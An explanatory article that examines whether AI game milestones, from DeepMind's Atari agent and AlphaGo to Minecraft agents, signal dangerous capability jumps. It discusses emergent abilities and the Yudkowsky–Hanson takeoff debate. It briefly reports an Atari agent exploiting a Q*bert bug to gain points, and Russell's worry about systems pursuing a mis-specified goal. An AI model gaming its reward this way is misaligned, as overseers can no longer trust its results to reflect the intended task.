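# Do AI game-playing milestones signal dangerous jumps in capability?

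## How a game result becomes a claim about danger

A game milestone is a publicised first by an AI system playing a game, such as beating a champion or finishing a game that no program had finished before. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached an early one when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Reports of these results often include a second claim, that the system shows artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with no agreed definition) or that something dangerous is coming.

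In June 2022, for example, the AI developer OpenAI showed a program that had learned to play Minecraft, a game of building and survival, mostly from online videos of people playing it. With some extra training it could craft diamond tools, which OpenAI said usually takes a proficient human over 20 minutes. GamesRadar's *This AI learned to play Minecraft after watching 70,000 hours of YouTube* mentions only the game in its headline, but a few lines into the article is a joke that "it looks like we're one step closer to Terminator becoming a true story". A Czech news report, iDNES.cz's *Umělá inteligence už umí hrát Minecraft, naučila se to ze sledování YouTube*, ends less jokingly with the suggestion that a future under the tyranny of machines might be nearer than people would like. Neither article includes any of the several inferences needed to get from crafting diamond tools to that kind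 of danger.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Many of the best-known game-playing systems of the 2010s used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program acts, the game returns a reward (points or a win), and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a model playing the same game in simulation repeatedly, sometimes millions of times, until it becomes proficient.

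Language models have reached most of the more recent milestones. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it to predict text and often images, then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. This further training also uses reinforcement learning, so a system can be both a language model and a reinforcement learning system.

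A language model only turns input into output, so it needs other software to play a game. This software, called the harness, gives the model observations of the game, stores its notes, offers it tools and carries out its actions, such as pressing buttons. The model and harness together form an agent, which is an AI system that acts repeatedly in an environment to reach a goal.

Harnesses differ a great deal, even for one game, so two results described as "an AI playing Minecraft" can come from quite different tests. OpenAI's 2022 program played through simulated mouse and keyboard input. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had beaten the game's final boss. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, each agent controlled its character through Mineflayer, an open-source library that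 lets a program steer a Minecraft player, and the four shared a memory and the in-game chat. They wrote and ran 2,783 programs.

Researchers like games because the rules are predictable, the goal is usually clear, the game supplies the score, and a computer can replay it as often as the budget allows. The drawback is that these same features make games unlike the real world. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, DeepMind's own account of its work on games, concede that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books".

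### Five questions

Any game milestone that someone offers as evidence of danger raises the same five questions:

1. What did the system do, and under what conditions?
2. How much of the result came from the model, and how much from the harness, human help or the training data?
3. Does the skill transfer?
4. Was the gain a jump?
5. Does the ability bear on severe harm?

Conditions include the difficulty setting, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the human baseline, which is the human performance used for comparison, including who was tested and how. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* adds that the agents died 605 times and played on Easy. These details don't make the result false, but they change what the agents can be said to have achieved. Different conditions can also change a score a lot when the model stays the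 same. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for agents that use websites, reports that the model Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the hard tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps, and 76.5% with a limit of 200.

It is hard to judge how much credit a model deserves for a game result. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of work by the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, notes that language models' successes in well-known games often rely on elaborate scaffolding built for that game, and that performance drops sharply without it. Another problem is contamination, the presence of a test's content in a model's training data. For a popular game, that content might be a walkthrough, a map or thousands of forum posts about one puzzle. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the general point that when developers do not disclose their training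 data, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned the underlying function or retrieves the answer from memory. Following a remembered walkthrough for many hours is still an ability, but a different one from working out an unfamiliar world.

Transfer is the use of a skill learned in one task on a different task. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have a poor record of transfer; according to NYU's summary, changing the colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make a trained agent useless. Transfer by a system is different from people reusing its methods. Moufarek and Bolton connect DeepMind's game programs to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, but people applied the methods to that problem. Moufarek and Bolton write only that the skills of their current game agents "may one day transfer" to real problems.

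A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks or automate AI research. AI developers tie their safety thresholds to such abilities. Some game results involve similar abilities. DeepMind's Minecraft team, quoted by Engadget, wrote that the agents had to follow one plan for over a day, through "thousands of dependent steps", and a long intrusion into a computer network would require something similar. Tests on networks are needed to find out whether the model can do this there.

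A claim of a "dangerous capability jump" needs a good answer to all five questions. "Capability" implies that the model did the work and that the skill exists outside one game. "Jump" implies a comparison with what came before, and "dangerous" implies a route to harm. None of these words can be checked until the conditions are known. A model can be very dangerous without any jump if, for example, its skill at breaking into computers improves at the expected rate, and a sudden improvement at a puzzle game may be a real jump that poses no danger. A bad answer to any of the questions invalidates only the inference from the game, since a model with an unimpressive game record could still be dangerous for reasons that no game would reveal.

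### What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend on the same measure predicts. Identifying one requires several earlier results on that measure, obtained under comparable conditions. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provided such a trend for its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months in METR's data from that year. A model with twice the horizon of one released seven months earlier would match the trend. A model with eight times the horizon after the same seven months would be a jump, because the trend would take 21 months to produce that gain.

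Game milestones fit this definition badly. Whether an AI has finished a game is a yes-or-no measure that stays at "no" for years and then changes to "yes", so any first success will look like a sudden jump, regardless of how the underlying capability changed.

Some arithmetic shows how large the illusion can be. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰⁰. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find how many steps a system can complete with a chosen probability *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

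| Success per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Small, regular improvements at each step can turn a system that nearly always fails to complete a run into one that usually succeeds. Suppose a run takes 100 steps and any error spoils it. If each new model halves the error rate of the last, starting from 5% per step, the chance of a clean run goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. Newspapers would probably notice around the third model, and people who see only completed runs would see a sudden jump in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about time horizons, which are roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step. The same trend looks flat or explosive depending on whether a reader sees the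 error rate or the time horizon.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that *p* stays constant and that the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and then show that real models break them. They gave models a table of words and numbers and told them, turn by turn, which number to add to a running total, so that no planning was necessary. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best performer in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, although models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. *h1* (2025) found something similar with chained school mathematics problems. Its starting model solved single problems 82.8% of the time, so independent steps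 would give about 69% for chains of two and 57% for chains of three. The measured figures were 35.1% and 20.1%.

Games often let players recover from mistakes, whereas *p*¹⁰⁰ assumes that all 100 steps must succeed. The Minecraft agents, for example, died 605 times and still won. The formula explains why a sudden jump in game results need not mean a sudden jump in the model's ability, but it should not serve as a forecast for any particular game.

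### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had much the same argument about language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at small sizes, but its score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA rose sharply at 68 billion. They argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models. This is a safety concern because a dangerous ability might arrive in the same way.

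*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these cliffs come from the choice of metric. Its model uses the same arithmetic as above. If an answer has *L* tokens (the small chunks in which a model writes text) and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly the accuracy per token raised to the power *L*. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's answers to addition and multiplication problems by how many tokens were wrong, the cliff became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They could produce the same effect in image-processing networks, which improved smoothly but seemed to acquire a sudden skill when the researchers counted only images reconstructed to within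 a fixed error.

They found that small models that seemed to score zero scored a little above chance when tested on more questions. A test with few trials can't show whether a model never succeeds or only rarely does, and a publicised playthrough is often a single trial.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, was less careful in its account for the public, which cited Schaeffer for the view that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". This is the same kind of step as the one from Minecraft to Terminator, except that it leads to reassurance instead of alarm.

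One of the two kinds of reply disputes the facts. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, a task where even a smooth measure shows a sharp bend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the smooth measures themselves, because a model's Brier score, which grades the probabilities it assigns to each option, can improve even when the model has learned nothing about which answer belongs to which question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training on several continuous measures, though in small models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer's explanation looks strong for the arithmetic tasks and for most of BIG-Bench, but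 it does not cover every case, and the paper never claimed that it did.

The other reply is that the curve is smooth but this doesn't settle much. Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and has no use for 37. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete in training whose jump height grows steadily while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply within a short period. Many tasks outside the laboratory have a real threshold like this because every part has to work, and often nobody can list the parts until someone has done the whole task. In those cases a smooth trend exists but gives little warning.

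This second reply matters a lot for severe harm. Suppose an intrusion succeeds only if all 100 of its steps do. At 95% reliability per step, it works about once in 170 attempts, and at 99%, more than once in three. A researcher tracking the steps would not call that improvement a jump, even though it greatly increases the danger. Being able to retry also lowers the per-step reliability an attacker needs. With the 95% system, an attacker who can try 170 times without being noticed has nearly two chances in three of getting through at least once.

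## DeepMind's Atari agent, 2013 to 2015

In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The paper describes a program, known as the Deep Q-Network or DQN, that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. DeepMind gave the program no description of any game. It received the screen image, the changes in score, a signal when a game ended and a list of possible actions, and had to learn by trial and error which joystick movements scored points. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published a larger version of the experiment, with 49 games, which Moufarek and Bolton credit with helping to start the modern era of reinforcement learning with neural networks.

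### How DQN learned from pixels and score

Earlier programs that learned Atari games mostly relied on features that people had designed, such as a rule for separating objects by colour. DQN instead used a convolutional neural network, which suits images because it applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture. In the 2015 version, software shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and passed the four most recent frames to the network together, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network produced one number for each available action.

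Each number estimates the value of an action, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write this as *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation and *a* the action. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the Nature paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, gives an example from Pong, a simple table-tennis game. When the ball is some way from the agent's paddle, every action has a value of about 0.7. A moment later, "up" still has a high value, but "down" has dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point. Apart from a small share of random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest number.

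The difficulty is that nobody can supply the correct values for training. DQN gets around this with a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings immediately plus the value of the best action in the situation that follows, slightly reduced because it lies in the future:

target = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a discount factor, which DeepMind set at 0.99. Suppose the network values "left" at 2.0, the agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 1.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.49, so training adjusts the parameters to raise the estimate from 2.0 towards 2.49. The target is itself partly an estimate, but it also includes the real reward. Over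 millions of updates, information about scoring spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

Researchers already knew that this kind of learning could become unstable with neural networks, and the Nature paper used two remedies. The first was experience replay. DQN stored its most recent million frames of play and trained on small random batches of them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order teaches little. It can also produce a feedback loop, because a network that currently rates moving left highest will mostly collect, and so learn from, experience of moving left. Random batches reduce both problems by mixing frames from different points in play, and they let the program use each experience several times.

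The other remedy, the target network, was new in the 2015 version. Raising the estimate for one action often raises the estimates for the next screen too, which raises the target, so the target can keep moving away as the network adjusts its estimates towards it. DeepMind therefore calculated the targets with an older copy of the network, which stayed frozen for a fixed number of updates before a fresh copy replaced it. Performance suffered when the researchers switched off either remedy. The deterioration was severe without replay, according to *From Pixels to Actions*, a post by two of the paper's authors (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015).

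Some design choices limited what DQN could learn. During training, every gain in score counted as +1 and every loss as −1. This let DeepMind use the same settings for games with very different scoring, but it meant the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. The discount factor of 0.99 also gave distant rewards very little weight. The agent chose an action about 15 times per second, so a reward one minute away was about 900 steps in the future and was multiplied by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or roughly one ten-thousandth.

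### The results

Mnih and colleagues scored their agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. The formula, from the 2015 paper, is (program − random) / (human − random). The table applies it to the average scores in the 2013 paper.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
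| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

On Pong and Breakout this looks like a real jump. The best earlier method reached only about 20% of the human level on Pong and 16% on Breakout, and because the scores are graded, the jump isn't an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. But two earlier methods are little evidence of a trend, and on Seaquest the same agent only raised the score from 2% to 6% of the human level. Mnih and colleagues said the agent did worst on three games because they require strategies that extend over a long time.

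The 2015 experiment had a stronger design. DeepMind chose the settings through an informal search on five games, then kept them fixed for the other 44. In 2013, the researchers had given Space Invaders its own setting because the agent received only every fourth frame, and the enemy lasers blinked at a rhythm that kept them out of those frames. For the Nature paper, they merged each frame with the one before it in every game, so Space Invaders no longer needed an exception.

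According to the methods section of the Nature paper, "a different network was trained on each game", so the 49 results come from 49 networks with the same design. Each network trained on 50 million frames, which is around 38 days of continuous play because the agent saw one frame in four.

The human baseline was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. Mnih and colleagues counted a score of 75% or more on the human scale as human level. DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best existing learning methods on 43. It did best on Video Pinball and worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must fetch keys and open doors before scoring much. Mnih and colleagues overstated the result in one place, where they list River Raid, a shooting game,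 among the games in which DQN "excels", although their chart shows it as one of the 20 that fell short of 75%.

### What people claimed from it

In Nature, DeepMind described its aim as a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of skills, and called this "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". Kumaran and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, called DQN "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" of its kind, and suggested that such technology might one day let a Google app plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Choi's *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* quotes Hassabis speaking of a "single general-learning system". He was more modest in Jacobson's article for the American broadcaster PBS, where he called "smart, general purpose machines" the ultimate goal and DQN "a first baby step".

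Other people had gone further by then. Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), by a team trying to reproduce the program, applied the term AGI to a system that had mastered three games out of seven. The article says the 2013 paper was almost all that anyone knew about DeepMind, which Google had just bought for 500 million euros. The London Review of Books (2016) gives the price as £400 million and recalls that it seemed large for a company "mainly famous for DQN". The price was evidence of what Google expected from the approach, but outsiders could easily have mistaken it for evidence of how close the company was to general intelligence.

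Much of the confusion comes from the word "general". DQN was a general method because the same design and settings produced good players of many games, using almost no knowledge about any of them. That was new, and it has held up. But a network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Even careful writers still confuse the method with the trained networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits DeepMind with training "a single convolutional neural network" to play the 49 games. The result in Nature used a separate network for each game, and a single network that played all of them would have been far more impressive.

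### Russell's newborn

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compared DQN to a newborn. In some retellings, he describes a baby that masters video games within a day of its birth. His remark in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) was shorter: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." The interview took place at the American Physical Society's March 2015 meeting in San Antonio, where he was giving a lecture on the future of AI.

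The force of the remark depends on what "that" refers to. In the article, the remark follows the magazine's description of a network that learned to play Atari games "better than humans in a matter of hours". The hours can only be computing time, since the Nature paper reports 38 days of play for each game, over 450 times as much as the tester's practice. "Better than humans" also leaves out the 20 games below the 75% line. A closer analogy would be 49 newborns, each of whom plays one game for 38 days and can do nothing else afterwards. That would be much less like possession, but still strange, because DQN started with no knowledge of balls, walls or enemies, whereas the tester had a lifetime of seeing and moving.

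Other outlets repeated the remark along with the magazine's wording. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) reprinted both. The Conversation's *Business is waking up to the idea of deep learning* changed "better than humans" to "a superhuman level", but also noted that the program did badly at Pac-Man, where a player has to plan around the ghosts.

Russell, who made the most alarming comparison, did not regard DQN itself as dangerous. In the rest of the interview, he said there were games where it "just doesn't get it", because a person would think "unlock the door" and the program had no such concept, only single joystick movements. He expected another large increase in capability if somebody solved that problem, and thought that solving two or three such problems might be enough to get from the AI of 2015 to human-level AI. He worried about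 future systems that pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively, and that worry didn't rest on Atari scores. He noted that DQN could not tamper with its own score counter because it could only act inside the game.

### What an Atari score measures

"Human level" in these papers means the level of one tester under particular conditions. On Pong in 2013, the human expert typically lost to the game's built-in opponent by three points, so a program could exceed human level by outscoring someone who usually lost. The choice of player matters a lot. If the 2015 tester had scored twice as far above random play, every percentage would have halved, and a game at 140% would have dropped to 70%, below the threshold for human level. Mnih and colleagues note that their human scores were much higher than those in an earlier Atari paper. With two hours of practice and five-minute rounds, even a strong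 player could not build up a record score. DQN's results therefore support a comparison with a competent person who has recently picked up the game, but not the label "superhuman", if that means better than the best players.

A second possible weakness is memorisation. An emulator (software that imitates the console) can replay a game identically if it receives the same inputs, so a program might succeed by learning one long sequence of button presses. HyperNEAT, an earlier system that evolved a separate network for each game, had already done this, finding sequences that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. To prevent it, DeepMind started each test game from different random conditions and replaced 5% of the agent's choices with random actions. No single memorised sequence could work under these conditions, so the scores are good evidence that DQN responded to what was on the screen.

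However, the precautions left the game itself unchanged. Each network faced the same colours, layouts and speeds in the test as in training. Togelius and colleagues describe agents trained by reinforcement learning as sensitive to changed colours and positions, but such a test would not reveal that sensitivity. The Nature results therefore don't show whether DQN understood Breakout well enough to cope with a paddle of a different colour, as a person who has learned the game can.

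A score can also be high for reasons the game's designers never intended. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2018) learned Atari games from pixels and rewards by a different method, evolution strategies, which makes random changes to a network and keeps the ones that raise the score. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) reported that in Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, the agent found a software bug that gave it points and a way to advance by killing its own character. The agent received only the screen and the score, so nothing in its input distinguished a bug from good play.

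The agent that exploited the Q\*bert bug was not DQN, and we can infer little from it about DQN's own scores. It does make any high score weaker evidence of skill at the game. It also bears on safety, because Russell was concerned about a system that optimises the wrong goal, and this very simple system did so without any general intelligence. The bug is better evidence for that concern than DQN's results are for a dangerous ability, but it is still weak evidence because the consequences stayed inside the game.

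### Agent57 and Atari learning since

DeepMind and other groups spent the following years working on the games DQN could not play. The usual test grew to 57 games, and the threshold rose from 75% to 100% of the human score. By 2020, the best systems passed that threshold on 51 and 52 games, according to KDnuggets' *DeepMind Unveils Agent57, the First AI Agents that Outperforms Human Benchmarks* (2020). Kahn's *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* (2020) describes how one of these systems, MuZero, used the same algorithm for Atari as for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned the games without being given the rules.

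Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first agent to pass the threshold on all 57 games. It added a controller that adjusted the learning process to each game. Earlier agents had fallen short for years on the last few games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The step from 52 to 57 completed the set, but in number of games it was the end of a steady climb, and smaller than the progress from DQN to the systems just before Agent57. MIT Technology Review called Agent57 more versatile than earlier game-playing programs but still not versatile enough.

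Agent57 also needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, according to Synced (2022), or about 42 years at the console's speed of 60 frames per second. The tester in the Nature study had needed about two hours per game. In 2022 a DeepMind team modified Agent57 and reached the human baseline on all 57 games with 390 million frames, or roughly 75 days of play. This 200-fold reduction in two years was arguably a more significant advance than the last five games, because needing so much play keeps such methods from being used on tasks where practice is slow or expensive.

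Atari games no longer separate good learning systems from the human baseline, and researchers now also use them to test language models. Transferring skills to unfamiliar games took longer, and progress on that came from work outside Atari. Fortune (2021) described DeepMind agents that had practised many games in one simulated world and could then play unfamiliar ones there without further training. Five years later, Moufarek and Bolton sum up the earlier work as showing that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". DeepMind's current game agent, SIMA 2, runs on the Gemini language model, follows instructions in ordinary language and plays several commercial games through the keyboard and mouse. It doesn't learn each game from a score. DeepMind describes its play as human-like.

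## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and the argument about sudden takeoff

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround more territory. The match drew worldwide press coverage and the attention of several governments. It also revived an argument from 2008 about whether a single AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. In October 2017 DeepMind added new evidence to that argument with AlphaGo Zero, which became much stronger than AlphaGo without learning from any human games.

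### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go has no hidden information, so a computer could in principle find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end. But a player typically has about 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences, far too many to search. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²⁴. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks that make the search manageable. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

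DeepMind trained the networks in three stages. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions on an online Go server. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against its own earlier versions, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it had won. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, the copy played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. DeepMind used only one position per game because a value network trained on complete human games had memorised their outcomes. That network's error on new positions was almost twice its error on the training data. The stages took about three weeks, one day and one week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

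During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. In each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.40 and nine earlier visits, while move B has 0.45, 0.30 and one visit. If the constant of proportionality is 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 and B scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The search therefore tries B next, although A has the higher average so far.

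When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a much simpler program. It then updated *Q* for every move along the path. When its thinking time ran out, it played the move the search had visited most.

### AlphaGo Zero's self-play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a simpler design. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which outputs both the move probabilities *p* and the estimated result *v*. It began with random parameters, so its first games were random too. For each move in these games, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which produced a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually better than *p* because the search has looked ahead. Training then reduced the following quantity, where *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

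(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first part grows when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second grows when it gives a low probability to moves that the search ranked highly. A small extra term discourages very large parameters. The network learns to predict immediately what the search found by looking ahead. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

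DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. Training ran for about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. For comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

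A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table compares its record with those of earlier versions. The ratings come from a DeepMind tournament with five seconds per move. They use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Opponent and date | Result | Hardware for playing | Rating |
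|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, European champion, October 2015 | 5–0 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Top professionals online, January 2017 | 60–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo's results also depended on the conditions of play. Fan Hui lost all five formal games but won two of five informal games at a faster pace. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 program. Looking ahead with a perfect model of the game added more than 2,000 points.

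The three days of training also involved more computation and play than the figure may suggest. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games take over nine years of search, so DeepMind must have run on the order of a thousand copies in parallel. It used the four TPUs in the table only for the matches, and another 64 GPU workers to adjust the network's parameters. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000 games, less than 4% of the program's total.

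### The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their earlier exchange about a scenario they called "foom", in which one small AI system improves so quickly that it becomes more capable than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky thought this likely enough to be a central worry. Hanson thought AI would advance through many contributions from many companies, with no one far ahead.

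Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, argued that events had followed his model because DeepMind had one big insight and overtook everybody else without buying components from the companies that already sold Go programs. He also cited the five months between AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol as an example of how quickly a company can turn a promising result into a much stronger one.

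*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that DeepMind got a better Go player by throwing away all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries, and that the program that replaced this knowledge was simple. It adds that computer Go went from never having beaten a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, with no AI improving its own design. If even a system that clearly lacks general intelligence can do this, Yudkowsky argued, we shouldn't expect general AI to arrive slowly, one domain at a time, with help from a whole market of suppliers.

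Hanson accepted most of the facts but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like the methods that let computers sort lists or fit lines to data far better than people can. Computer science has found many such tools, and together they haven't produced general intelligence. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He had already argued in 2016 that a Go program has about as wide a range of abilities as an ordinary software product, and that single products sometimes improve suddenly. A human-level general AI would need a range more like that of a whole nation's economy, where thousands of separate innovations average out into steady growth.

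Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whether general intelligence is more like one tool or a huge collection of them. AlphaGo Zero provides some evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because someone holding a plausible version of Hanson's view would have expected centuries of human expertise to be hard to replace. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) adds a little more, since DeepMind applied a similar method, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi as well as Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, as it had with Atari, and three board games are a small part of the range of tasks in an economy.

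Yudkowsky also relied too heavily on the Atari results. He described DQN as a single program that learned superhuman play on dozens of games, which overstates how general and how strong it was.

### Is Go like the tasks that matter?

Success at Go signals danger only if Go resembles tasks with economic or military value, and in most respects it doesn't. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a computer can play out any continuation and determine exactly who won. AlphaGo Zero's search and training both depend on this. Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither has hidden information. A general planning a campaign or a company launching a product has no exact simulator to practice on. At one day per real-world attempt, 4.9 million practice attempts would take over 13,000 years.

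Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He replied that humans also took centuries to learn Go, and that sceptics were now relying on a new assumption, that the real world contains lessons which even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. The objection does assume this, but the assumption is reasonable because thinking faster doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner. The objection is weaker for tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a formal proof or finding an input that crashes a program. Automatic trial and error on such tasks could plausibly produce the kind of rapid gain that Yudkowsky had in mind, and some of these tasks are relevant to severe harm.

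### What each side predicted

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had published a forecast that a program would beat a top professional in 2016. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He took this to mean that reality was more extreme than his position, but the admission weakens the claim that he had made a successful prediction. An event supports a theory most when the theory made it more likely in advance than its rival did. Yudkowsky's model allowed sudden gains from one insight but didn't specify where or when, and Hanson's model also allowed sudden gains in single products.

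One prediction came before the result. While the first game against Lee still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three games, rather than four or five. He reasoned that AI spends very little time near human level, so a close match would be a coincidence. AlphaGo won four games. However, two equal players would also produce a 4–1 or 5–0 result in 37.5% of five-game matches, so AlphaGo's win only weakly supports his reasoning.

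People have exaggerated how surprising the match was. Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He may have had a particular group in mind, but just before the match the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both put the chance at around 65%. AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui was more surprising. Silver and colleagues called it a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Some specialists had said so, but others had publicly disagreed, and nobody seems to have surveyed experts systematically.

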